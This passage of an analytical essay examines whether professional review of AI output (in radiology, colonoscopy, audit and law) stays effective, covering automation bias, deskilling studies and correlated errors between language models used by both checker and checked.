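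All these experiments contained far more errors than a good tool makes in ordinary work. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the test suggestions were wrong, as was half of the flawed set in the Pakistani trial. Frequent errors should keep people alert, so people may catch a smaller share of rare errors than the experiments suggest. But a doctor who has a real patient and could lose their licence may try harder than a volunteer with an invented patient. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

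### Whether a better tool makes people try less

These experiments show that wrong advice misleads professionals. The researchers did not vary how good the tool was, so they did not test whether people check less as it improves. Dell'Acqua varied the tool's quality in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, but studied recruiters, who are not a gatekeeping profession.

He starts from a simple model in which a reviewer can either follow the tool without effort or spend effort C and be certain of getting the answer right. A right answer is worth 1, so the reviewer will make the effort only when the tool's chance of being wrong on that case is greater than C. If C is 0.1, the reviewer checks cases where the tool is more than 10% likely to be wrong and accepts the tool's answer on the rest. A more precise tool leaves fewer cases above that threshold, so the reviewer works less.

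The combined accuracy of the reviewer and the tool is then U-shaped as the tool improves. Every final decision is right if the tool is useless, because the reviewer checks everything, or if it is perfect, even though nobody checks. In between, the reviewer accepts some of the tool's mistakes without checking, so improving a poor tool can make the final decisions worse. The model's assumption that effort always produces the right answer exaggerates this effect. The model also leaves out that the reviewer does the work of checking, while investors or patients bear most of the harm from a mistake. That should lead gatekeepers to accept more of the tool's answers unchecked than the public would want.

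Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their applications. He knew the applicants' actual ability from an international skills test. Some recruiters worked alone. Others received recommendations from an AI that was perfect, right about 85% of the time or right about 75% of the time, and they knew roughly how good it was. Recruiters with the worse AI spent more time on the applications, followed the recommendation less automatically and improved as they went along. They also judged the applications more accurately than recruiters with the better AI.

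Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that last result. By his reading of the paper, recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one, so the two AI groups differed by one percentage point. The gap was clearer on a measure that took account of the recruiters' confidence, but it only just reached statistical significance. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the descriptions said that one tool had performed "very well" and the other "well", so recruiters may have been reacting to the praise. Collins expects the accuracy difference not to replicate, but he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

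That seems right, and the second premise is about time and effort. There is reasonably good evidence that recruiters tried less with a better tool, consistent with older laboratory work on monitoring, but only weak evidence that they made worse decisions.

The effect came mainly from more experienced recruiters, who did well with the worse AI and badly with the better one. But among the radiologists and pathologists, experience gave some protection against wrong advice. Perhaps experienced people are better at recognising errors when they look, but also skip checks that seem a waste of time. A firm can't assume that a senior reviewer will solve the problem.

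### Trusting a tool the right amount

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu respond to this kind of evidence by arguing that bad advice from humans misleads doctors too, and that the goal should be calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches the adviser's accuracy. Sánchez describes a study that supports the first point. Physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. Automation bias may therefore be partly a general tendency to trust advice too much, which already occurs in hospitals when a junior doctor defers to a confident consultant.

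The reply weakens the claim that AI is uniquely corrupting, but it does not make the human check reliable. A tool can give an opinion on every case in a hospital, while a colleague gives one on a few cases a day, and the tool's wording sounds no less confident when its answer is a guess.

Researchers can put a number on trust when the answer is itself a number. The weight of advice is the distance a person moves towards the advice, divided by the distance they could have moved:

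weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight a person gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards it. If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumour cells, the AI suggests 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report from earlier research that people typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, while general practitioners using AI to assess cancer risk gave it about 0.54. A weight of 0.5 is roughly right when the adviser is independent and about as good as you are. But a doctor who always gives 0.5 is badly calibrated if the tool is excellent on common tumours and poor on rare ones. Professionals need to know where the tool fails to weight its advice well, and they learn this slowly from experience when errors are rare.

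Making AI advice easier to check may help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with or without advice from the LLM GPT-4. A diagnosis alone did not significantly improve their accuracy over no AI. A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning raised it by 12.2 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct the model's errors. Part of the gain may have come from more accurate advice, since the model was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not.

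AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study of six breast radiologists in which researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. Adding heatmaps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced the AI, cut automation bias among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. The most experienced readers still made a biased decision in about one in six of the altered cases. The study had two readers at each level of experience, so these figures are only suggestive.

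Auditors sometimes rely on a tool too little. Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, studied algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount advice from a computer more than the same advice from a person. Their experiment concerned complex estimates in a company's accounts, such as the value of assets that rarely trade. Either a human specialist at their firm or the firm's AI system gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's figure. Auditors proposed smaller corrections when the evidence came from the AI, particularly if management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

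An auditor who discounts an AI's evidence against management looks independent of the AI but ends up closer to the client's position. Professional scepticism is supposed to make auditors question management, but here they were more sceptical of the evidence against it. If the AI was right, discounting its evidence let an inflated figure stand.

These results are consistent with the finding that people defer to tools. Accepting a table that shows nothing wrong takes no effort, but accepting a warning means arguing with the client. An auditor could therefore accept the AI's clean results without checking them and play down its warnings, which would be the worst combination for investors. No experiment described here has tested whether the same auditors do both. Reluctance to confront the client can't fully explain the findings of Commerford and colleagues, because auditors who heard from the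 human specialist faced the same awkward conversation. Those who heard from the AI seem to have distrusted the source. How a firm presents its tool may matter here. Gies College of Business (2025) reports a later study by two members of the same team, in which the way a firm described its AI's ability to adapt affected how much people relied on it.

### Reviews that exist only on paper

Complacency usually sets in gradually, but a review can also be nominal from the first day if nobody has time to do it. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the American health insurer Cigna had such a process. A computer system called PxDx checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis. It passed mismatches to the company's doctors, who, according to the report, signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.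 Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. Nobody can read a medical file that fast, so if the figures are right, the doctors' signatures added only the appearance of medical judgment to the computer's list.

Cigna disputes the report. It says that PxDx is simple sorting technology, not AI, and that it speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures that patients have already had. Cigna is probably right that PxDx isn't AI, and that makes the case more useful, since a review can become a formality even without a persuasive machine. This requires only a large volume of cases, a default answer and an employer who is content with the result.

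Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. A ruling at that stage decides only whether the alleged conduct would be illegal, so it leaves open whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims in the way the patients say.

### How much error gets through

What the public ends up with depends on both the tool and the reviewer. If e is the tool's error rate and c is the reviewer's catch rate, then the share of outputs that are still wrong after review is

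remaining error = e(1 − c)

The numbers in this table are illustrative and do not come from any study.

| Tool's error rate (e) | Catch rate (c) | Errors per 1,000 outputs | Errors caught | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 (4%) |
| 5% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 (4%) |
| 2% | 5% | 20 | 1 | 19 (1.9%) |

The tool becomes twice as good between the first row and the second, but the public gains nothing because the reviewer catches far fewer errors. In the third row, fewer than half as many errors reach the public as in the first, even though the reviewer now corrects only one output in a thousand. At that point, the professional's signature adds little assurance beyond the tool's own accuracy.

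Once the tool's error rate falls below 4%, complacency cannot make things worse than they were in the first row, because even a reviewer who catches nothing leaves fewer errors than before. Showing that reviewers have stopped reading is therefore not enough to show that the public is harmed. Firms would have to measure a tool's error rate to know whether it has reached that point, and the surveys found little sign that they do.

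The formula weights all errors equally, although a missed cancer matters more than a misspelled name. It also leaves out false overrides, in which a reviewer replaces a correct output with a wrong one. If the reviewer in the third row wrongly changed 1% of the correct outputs, they would add nearly ten errors per thousand outputs while removing only one.

The 5% catch rate is also a guess. In the experiments, radiologists graded 20% to 46% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, and British readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI had missed. But those reviewers saw errors often. For a good tool, the most important catch rate is that of a professional who sees one error in fifty after a year of clean results, and none of these studies measured it.

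A low catch rate also leaves the public exposed if the tool gets worse. Suppose the tool in the third row receives an update, or starts reading an unfamiliar kind of contract, and its error rate goes back up to 10%. The reviewer from the first row would have kept the error rate after review at 4%. A reviewer who has come to catch only 5% of the errors would leave it at 9.5%, and may take a long time to notice the change.

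## Whether using AI erodes the skill needed to check it

The third premise is that relying on AI erodes the knowledge needed to check it. An auditor who has stopped paying attention can start again if a scandal or a strict manager gives them a reason to, but that won't help if they no longer know what a bad lease summary looks like. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, a reprint of a June 2026 Nature article, cites a survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying on AI too much.

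### Lost skill and lost effort

Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice, and never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* traces both terms to Berzin and Topol, along with a third, mis-skilling, which means learning the AI's mistakes. But people whose skill is intact can also do worse without AI, because they have got used to help and don't try as hard once it is gone.

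To distinguish reduced effort, lost skill and skill never learned, researchers would have to take the AI away and test people repeatedly, because a single test just after its removal can't show which is the cause. People who are merely trying less should recover within hours or days, or as soon as they have a reason to try. People who have lost the skill do badly even when they try, and need practice to recover. People who never learned it have no earlier score to return to, so researchers have to compare them with people who trained without AI.

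### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

The best evidence on working professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of patients in whom a doctor finds adenomas, called the adenoma detection rate, is a standard measure of quality because doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

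Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared unassisted procedures from the three months before the tool arrived with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The difference remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

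This study's deskilling result comes from a retrospective comparison of two periods, and patients were not randomly assigned to them. Some reviews call the study randomised, probably because the clinics were taking part in a randomised trial that compared AI days with non-AI days.

Other things also changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report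 how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel. Those times would have helped show whether the doctors were hurrying.

The results with the AI switched on are also odd. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, fewer than they had found unaided before the tool arrived, although randomised trials suggest that AI adds about eight percentage points. Either the doctors had become worse even with the tool on, or the patients or working conditions had changed in a way that lowered detection generally. The second explanation seems at least as likely. (After adjustment, this particular difference could have been chance.)

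The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, so a few individuals may account for much of the result. The clinics that started with the highest rates fell furthest. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers are most at risk. Budzyń and colleagues mention another possible explanation, regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

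Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had practised for an average of 27 years. Osmani suggests they may have changed their habits instead. In an article carried by The Hospitalist, two of the researchers told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior", which fits both explanations equally well.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. As a stand-in for adenoma detection, the Norwegian team counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

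| Doctors | Measure | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | Adenoma found | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more found | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | Polyp of 5 mm or more found | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues report observing no deskilling, but the trial can't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range includes an odds ratio as low as 0.76. That would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish drop.

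The trial has other limits. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the less experienced ones did their final phase about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed only 14 to 25 procedures in that phase. The doctors estimated polyp size by eye, and such estimates vary between doctors. Of the 13 doctors, six got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same.

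The two studies may not disagree, since their margins of error overlap. If they do disagree, timing could be the reason. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone, which would make it a temporary drop in effort rather than a lost skill.

A Japanese study fits poorly with that explanation. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The analysis covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors with high detection rates at the start kept improving, and the others did not change significantly. But the study wasn't randomised, and doctors can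 improve over three years for many reasons besides AI.

The difference could also come from what each study measured. In Poland the average number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and doctors found six cancers before and eight after. The loss was therefore mainly in less serious growths, and the Norwegian measure ignored any polyp under 5 mm. The Norwegian doctors may also have relied on AI less, so removing it had less effect. The experienced ones found no more polyps with AI than without it, and some of the doctors disliked its sound alert.

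Adenoma detection may not be a good measure of skill once AI is involved. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a 2026 letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the procedures without AI. The letter suggests AI may draw doctors' attention to trivial growths. If so, a doctor's detection rate could rise while they got worse at finding serious growths.

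Sánchez classifies the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding that needs more testing. That seems right. The Norwegian and Japanese studies, which are not among the nine Sánchez appraised, weaken the signal further.

### When people lose access to AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the largest, participants worked through 11 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of them, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. In a reading comprehension version, the figures were 76% and 89%. People who had used AI also skipped more questions in two of the experiments, but in the largest one the difference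 was small enough to be due to chance.

Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to do fractions. The participants who used AI may have lost interest once it was taken away, especially since their pay didn't depend on correct answers. The people who worked alone had also just practised on 11 problems. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts even to the next day.

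A longer study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), had people judge whether news items were real or fake over four weeks, with a chatbot's help for part of each session. The chatbot raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points while they used it. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy straight after using it had fallen by 15.3 points, but their unaided accuracy before using it had not changed significantly. This pattern is consistent with a temporary drop in vigilance. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports the fall but not the stable result. However, the study had only 67 participants, so it could have missed a modest lasting loss, and it is discouraging that a month of practice did not make people better at the task.

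Real deskilling probably takes years. Scientific American describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team looked at accountants who had worked for more than a decade with an automated accounting system that did not use AI. When the system was gone, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This evidence comes closest to the professions that check accounts, but it concerns doing routine accounting work, which is different from testing whether someone else did it properly.

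### How juniors learn to check

Audit and law firms train people partly by giving them dull work. Junior auditors read leases, match invoices to payments and count stock in warehouses. Junior lawyers review documents, look up precedents and check the citations in a partner's brief. Both see so many ordinary documents that an odd one later stands out, and a senior colleague corrects them when they miss something. *Ontological deskilling*, a paper on medicine, describes the worry that trainees lose this repetition and correction when their work shifts from doing a task to monitoring a machine.

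The evidence that AI is removing these tasks is mostly indirect. Surveys show that auditors use AI for planning, drafting and some testing, but not whose work it replaced. Lawyers expect juniors to take longer to earn trust, and Rinta-Kahila warns that the next generation in accounting and law may lack the foundations of their field, but both are forecasts.

There is better evidence that doing the work matters, but it comes from software. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library (a set of ready-made code). Half had an AI assistant. On a later quiz without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the assisted group had not completed the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest in debugging (finding and diagnosing errors). The programmers without AI had run into more errors and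 had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Seven programmers who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, almost the same as people without AI, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and because the programmers chose their own approach, the difference may be due to the more curious ones learning more.

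Most of these programmers had at least seven years' experience and were new only to this library. Senior professionals may therefore be at risk of never-skilling too. An audit partner who learned to check leases without AI may first encounter a carbon-credit contract through an AI summary, and never learn what such contracts usually contain.

AI can also teach. In *AI-driven intelligent training enhances clinical competence in oncology residency*, a randomised trial, trainee doctors who learned with an AI system scored 91.2% on retained skills after three months, against 76.8% for those with ordinary training. *Comparison of artificial intelligence assisted training and traditional learning paths*, which pools 12 randomised trials, found an advantage for surgery and other invasive procedures but none for assessment and diagnosis, which are closer to checking. These systems were designed for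 training, whereas a tool that a firm buys to get through 400 leases need not make a junior attempt the answer first.

### What nobody has measured

No before-and-after study like the Polish one seems to exist for auditors, lawyers or compliance officers. Endoscopists' detection rates were on record before AI arrived, but audit firms don't routinely count how many errors each auditor finds. Even within medicine, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans.

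In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that records of AI use show what people do with the tool, not what they could do without it. Fan proposes linking those records, with people's consent, to tests taken without AI, while varying whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback. An audit firm could run a small version by asking staff to find planted errors in files without using AI, once before it introduces a tool and every six months afterwards. It would need to tell staff that the results count, so that a low score reflects lost skill rather than lack of effort.

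The third premise is unproven for experienced professionals. It is more plausible for people learning something new, because Shen and Tamkin found a clear effect in under an hour. But nobody has shown that the effect lasts through years of training in audit or law.

### Which skills can safely lapse

Some skills may not be worth keeping. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes one possible future in which doctors' core skill shifts from memorising facts to critically checking what an AI produces. Few people mind that accountants no longer add long columns of numbers by hand, and the tasks forgotten by the accountants Rinta-Kahila studied matter mainly if the system fails or makes mistakes.

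Validating AI output depends on knowing how to do much of the work. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that people who learn only with AI may never become competent enough without it to recognise its errors. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering exact code syntax to matter less, but argue that people who supervise AI still have to read code, understand the concepts behind it and find errors. The AI users in their study did worst at debugging, the skill a supervisor most needs.

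By the same reasoning, an auditor can forget spreadsheet formulas but must be able to read a lease, estimate the debt it creates and know what evidence would settle a doubt. A lawyer can forget how to format a citation but must be able to read the case and judge whether it supports the argument. Doctors must be able to form a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion, or they have nothing to compare it with.

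Keeping these skills takes practice. Siddique suggests that doctors do some colonoscopies with the AI off, though nobody knows how many would be enough. Audit staff who read a random sample of leases to test the AI's table would also get this practice, but the reading would use up some of the time the tool saves.

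## What happens when the checker and the checked use the same AI

An attentive auditor who knows the subject can still miss an error in a company's work if the tool they check it with makes the same mistake. The fourth premise is that this happens often, because professionals and the people they check use the same AI models or very similar ones.

### Two kinds of independence

An auditor who is independent of the client has nothing to gain from approving the accounts. The checker's errors also need to be independent, so that the checker doesn't fail on the same cases as whoever did the work.

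Having no stake in the result is separate from being able to catch the AI's mistakes. Two auditors with no stake in a company will miss the same lease clause if both rely on a model that misreads it. The company's own accountant has an obvious interest in the result, but may well catch the model's mistake by reading the lease.

Professional rules deal mostly with conflicts of interest. Accounting Today's *AI cannot audit itself and the profession knows why*, an opinion article, lists three conditions that it says have defined audit independence for a century: the auditor must be independent of the company, have unrestricted access to its records, and apply a standard set by an outside authority. An auditor can meet all three while using the same AI model as the client. Nobody needed a rule about this when the client's bookkeeper and the auditor were different people working by hand. But according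 to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Moves Into High-Stakes Financial Judgments, Raising the Bar for Governance* (2026), AI is now used in the financial estimates and judgments that external auditors review.

### How often two checkers miss the same error

Suppose a bank uses an LLM to draft an estimate of how much its borrowers will fail to repay. The draft leaves out the fact that many of them work at a factory that is about to close. The auditor asks a related LLM whether the estimate is reasonable. Its answer leaves out the factory too, so the audit file now contains a test that found nothing wrong.

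How often this happens depends on the share of such problems that each tool misses, p and q, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ. The correlation is 0 if one tool's errors tell you nothing about the other's, and 1 if the two tools miss exactly the same cases. Then

P(both miss) = pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

The first term is the chance that two unrelated checkers would both miss a problem. The second is the extra overlap, which follows from the standard definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula to study AI models that check claims.

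If each tool misses 10% of problems, then in 1,000 estimates that each contain a trap like the factory, the company's tool misses 100. The auditor's tool catches 90 of those if the two tools' errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), 45 if ρ = 0.5 and none if ρ = 1, so the share of traps that both tools miss is 1%, 5.5% or 10%. When ρ = 1, the auditor "adds nothing", as *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) puts it.

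The auditor's tool is equally accurate in all three cases. A firm that tested it in isolation, however carefully, couldn't tell whether it would catch 90 of the client's errors or none. To find out, the firm would have to test it on mistakes the client's tool had made.

For numerical work, the formula slightly overstates the risk because it includes cases where both tools are wrong but give different answers. Those cases are less dangerous than ones where both give the same wrong answer, because people can notice the difference. If the company's tool estimates losses of £40 million and the auditor's estimates £70 million, someone will ask why.

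### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. In a set of 71 models, when two were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

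These comparisons probably exaggerate the problem. Some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, so even unrelated models would share more errors than random choice predicts. And when the answer key is wrong, models that give the right answer are counted as making the same error. But wrong answer keys can't explain all the shared errors, since Gorbett and colleagues found correlated errors even on simple factual statements whose labels are almost all correct.

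Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLMs from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is fairly close to deciding whether a clause in a lease supports a row in the table. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula turns this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

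Nine models whose errors correlate at ρ = 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time. An auditor who saw nine tools agree would probably expect a much lower error rate.

Many of Kohli's items were ambiguous, and an answer counted as correct if most of the 100 human annotators had chosen it, so some of these errors are differences of interpretation. But even on the items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only about 2.7 votes.

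Pairing models from different developers did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims in a test by Gorbett and colleagues. They compared 15 models from five families (sets of related models from one developer). Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when paired within a family and 8.9% when paired across families. With a second method, the share was slightly higher across families. The error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but switching families reduces only the second term of the formula. The first term, pq, depends on the models' accuracy, and the researchers conclude that accuracy matters more than family when choosing models. They took the models' judgments from internal activity instead of written answers, so the numbers could differ in ordinary use.

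Song (2026) reports more encouraging results in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, after planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by an LLM. Two reviews by the same LLM found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that LLM and one by a different developer's model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come more from using a better reviewer than from using a different one.

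*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, also reports that mixing model families helps. Errors among its 21 AI judges had a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Together the judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel, by contrast, did not clearly beat its best member.

The table shows what these correlations would mean for a company's tool and an auditor's tool that each miss 10% of problems.

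| Error correlation | Where it comes from | Both tools miss | Company's errors that the auditor's tool catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | Different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.34 | Different families (*SynthAVE*) | 4.1% | 59% |
| 0.36 | Same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 4.2% | 58% |
| 0.39 | Nine models, mostly different families (Kohli) | 4.5% | 55% |
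| 0.53 | Same family (*SynthAVE*) | 5.8% | 42% |
| 1 | Identical errors | 10.0% | 0% |

The fourth premise therefore seems right in a weaker form. A second AI catches considerably fewer errors than its accuracy suggests, but on these numbers it still catches roughly half of the first one's errors. None of these studies used audit evidence, and nobody seems to have measured the correlation between the tools that companies and their auditors use. If both use the same version of the same model with similar instructions, the correlation could be well above 0.53.

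Better models won't necessarily fix this. Suppose each tool's miss rate drops from 10% to 2%, but the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6, in line with the finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. The share of problems that both tools miss falls from 4.6% to 1.2%, but the auditor's tool catches only 39% of the problems the company's tool misses, down from 54%. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company.

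### Whether models favour their own work

Auditors look for errors and also judge whether management's explanation is convincing. An LLM may give a higher rating to an explanation that it wrote itself.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, tested this with eight recent models from four developers. Each model answered 620 real clinical questions from American physicians, then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written each one. Because a model that ranks its own answer first might have written the best one, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

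All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, with a range of 0.32 to 2.94. Telling the models who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, so hiding the names doesn't prevent it. The models probably respond to a familiar style or way of reasoning. The physicians' review of the answers is still incomplete, so the study can't yet show how often this bias leads models to prefer medically worse answers.

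The bias extends to other models in the same family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four older families compared pairs of answers written by other models. An answer received about 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in its own family than from the other judges. Much of this difference was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. The judges were also unreliable, picking a different winner 55% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

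Suppose a finance team asks an LLM to write and repeatedly polish a memo defending its loan-loss estimate. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) describes earlier research in which this kind of refinement made text more fluent but also strengthened the model's preference for it. If the auditor then asks the same model whether the memo is persuasive, the answer will probably be too favourable. This resembles a conflict of interest, even though neither the auditor nor the model gains from it.

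### People who trained together also share errors

A defender of AI could reply that human checkers were never independent either. Auditors learn from the same textbooks, sit the same exams and often work at firms that hire from each other. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* points out that even reviewers with nothing in common tend to miss the same hard cases. If two people each miss 10% of problems and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, then 2.8% of problems get past both, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

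Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine LLMs are worth. But the majority of annotators decided what counted as correct, so any error that most of them shared would count as correct. Kohli also treats annotators as interchangeable, but two auditors from one firm may be more alike than two strangers.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 is hard to interpret because even perfect forecasters can have correlated errors. If three of them all give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, since they are all scored against the same outcome. The human range comes from other research, so the gap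 between models and humans may partly reflect a difference in method.

People probably make the same mistakes as each other less often than LLMs do, but it's hard to say how much less. The bigger problem may be that a person's independence depends on when they see the AI's answer. The British breast screening readers did well on the difficult cases when they worked alone, but their errors became correlated with the AI's when they saw its output first.

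### Dependence on a few models

Algorithmic monoculture extends the problem from one company and one auditor to a whole economy, where many decision-makers rely on one model or a few similar ones. The name comes from farming, where planting a single crop everywhere can raise yields until one disease kills all of it. Spiro puts the number of major LLMs at three to five.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 employers used a randomly chosen LLM to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the employers would have been right to all reject them. But an applicant whom LLMs undervalue can't get around this by applying elsewhere.

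For audits, the danger is the reverse. A company with the kind of misstatement that these models overlook could pass with any auditor that relies on them, so changing auditors would not help much. An interviewee in Raconteur warns that such errors can "quietly cascade across multiple audits before anyone notices". Investors normally protect themselves from bad audits by owning shares in many companies, since the audits are unlikely to all be bad, but this protects them less if the audits share a flaw. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes a similar risk in asset management, where 21 investment methods run by the same language model could be "a single hidden bet".

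No firm has much reason to fix this alone, because each wants the most capable model available, even though the public might be safer if firms used a mixture. Sharing a model does have one advantage. Once someone finds a flaw, fixing the model fixes it for everyone, whereas a thousand auditors with their own misunderstandings have to be corrected one at a time.

The checker and the checked can also use the same AI within a single audit. AB magazine's *Audit's not so secret agents* reports that EY's AI agents can now help raise review notes, the queries a reviewer leaves on a colleague's work. It adds that agents for gathering evidence were due later in 2026. If one model both gathers and reviews the evidence, the firm loses some of the value of having a senior check a junior.

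### What the independence rules cover

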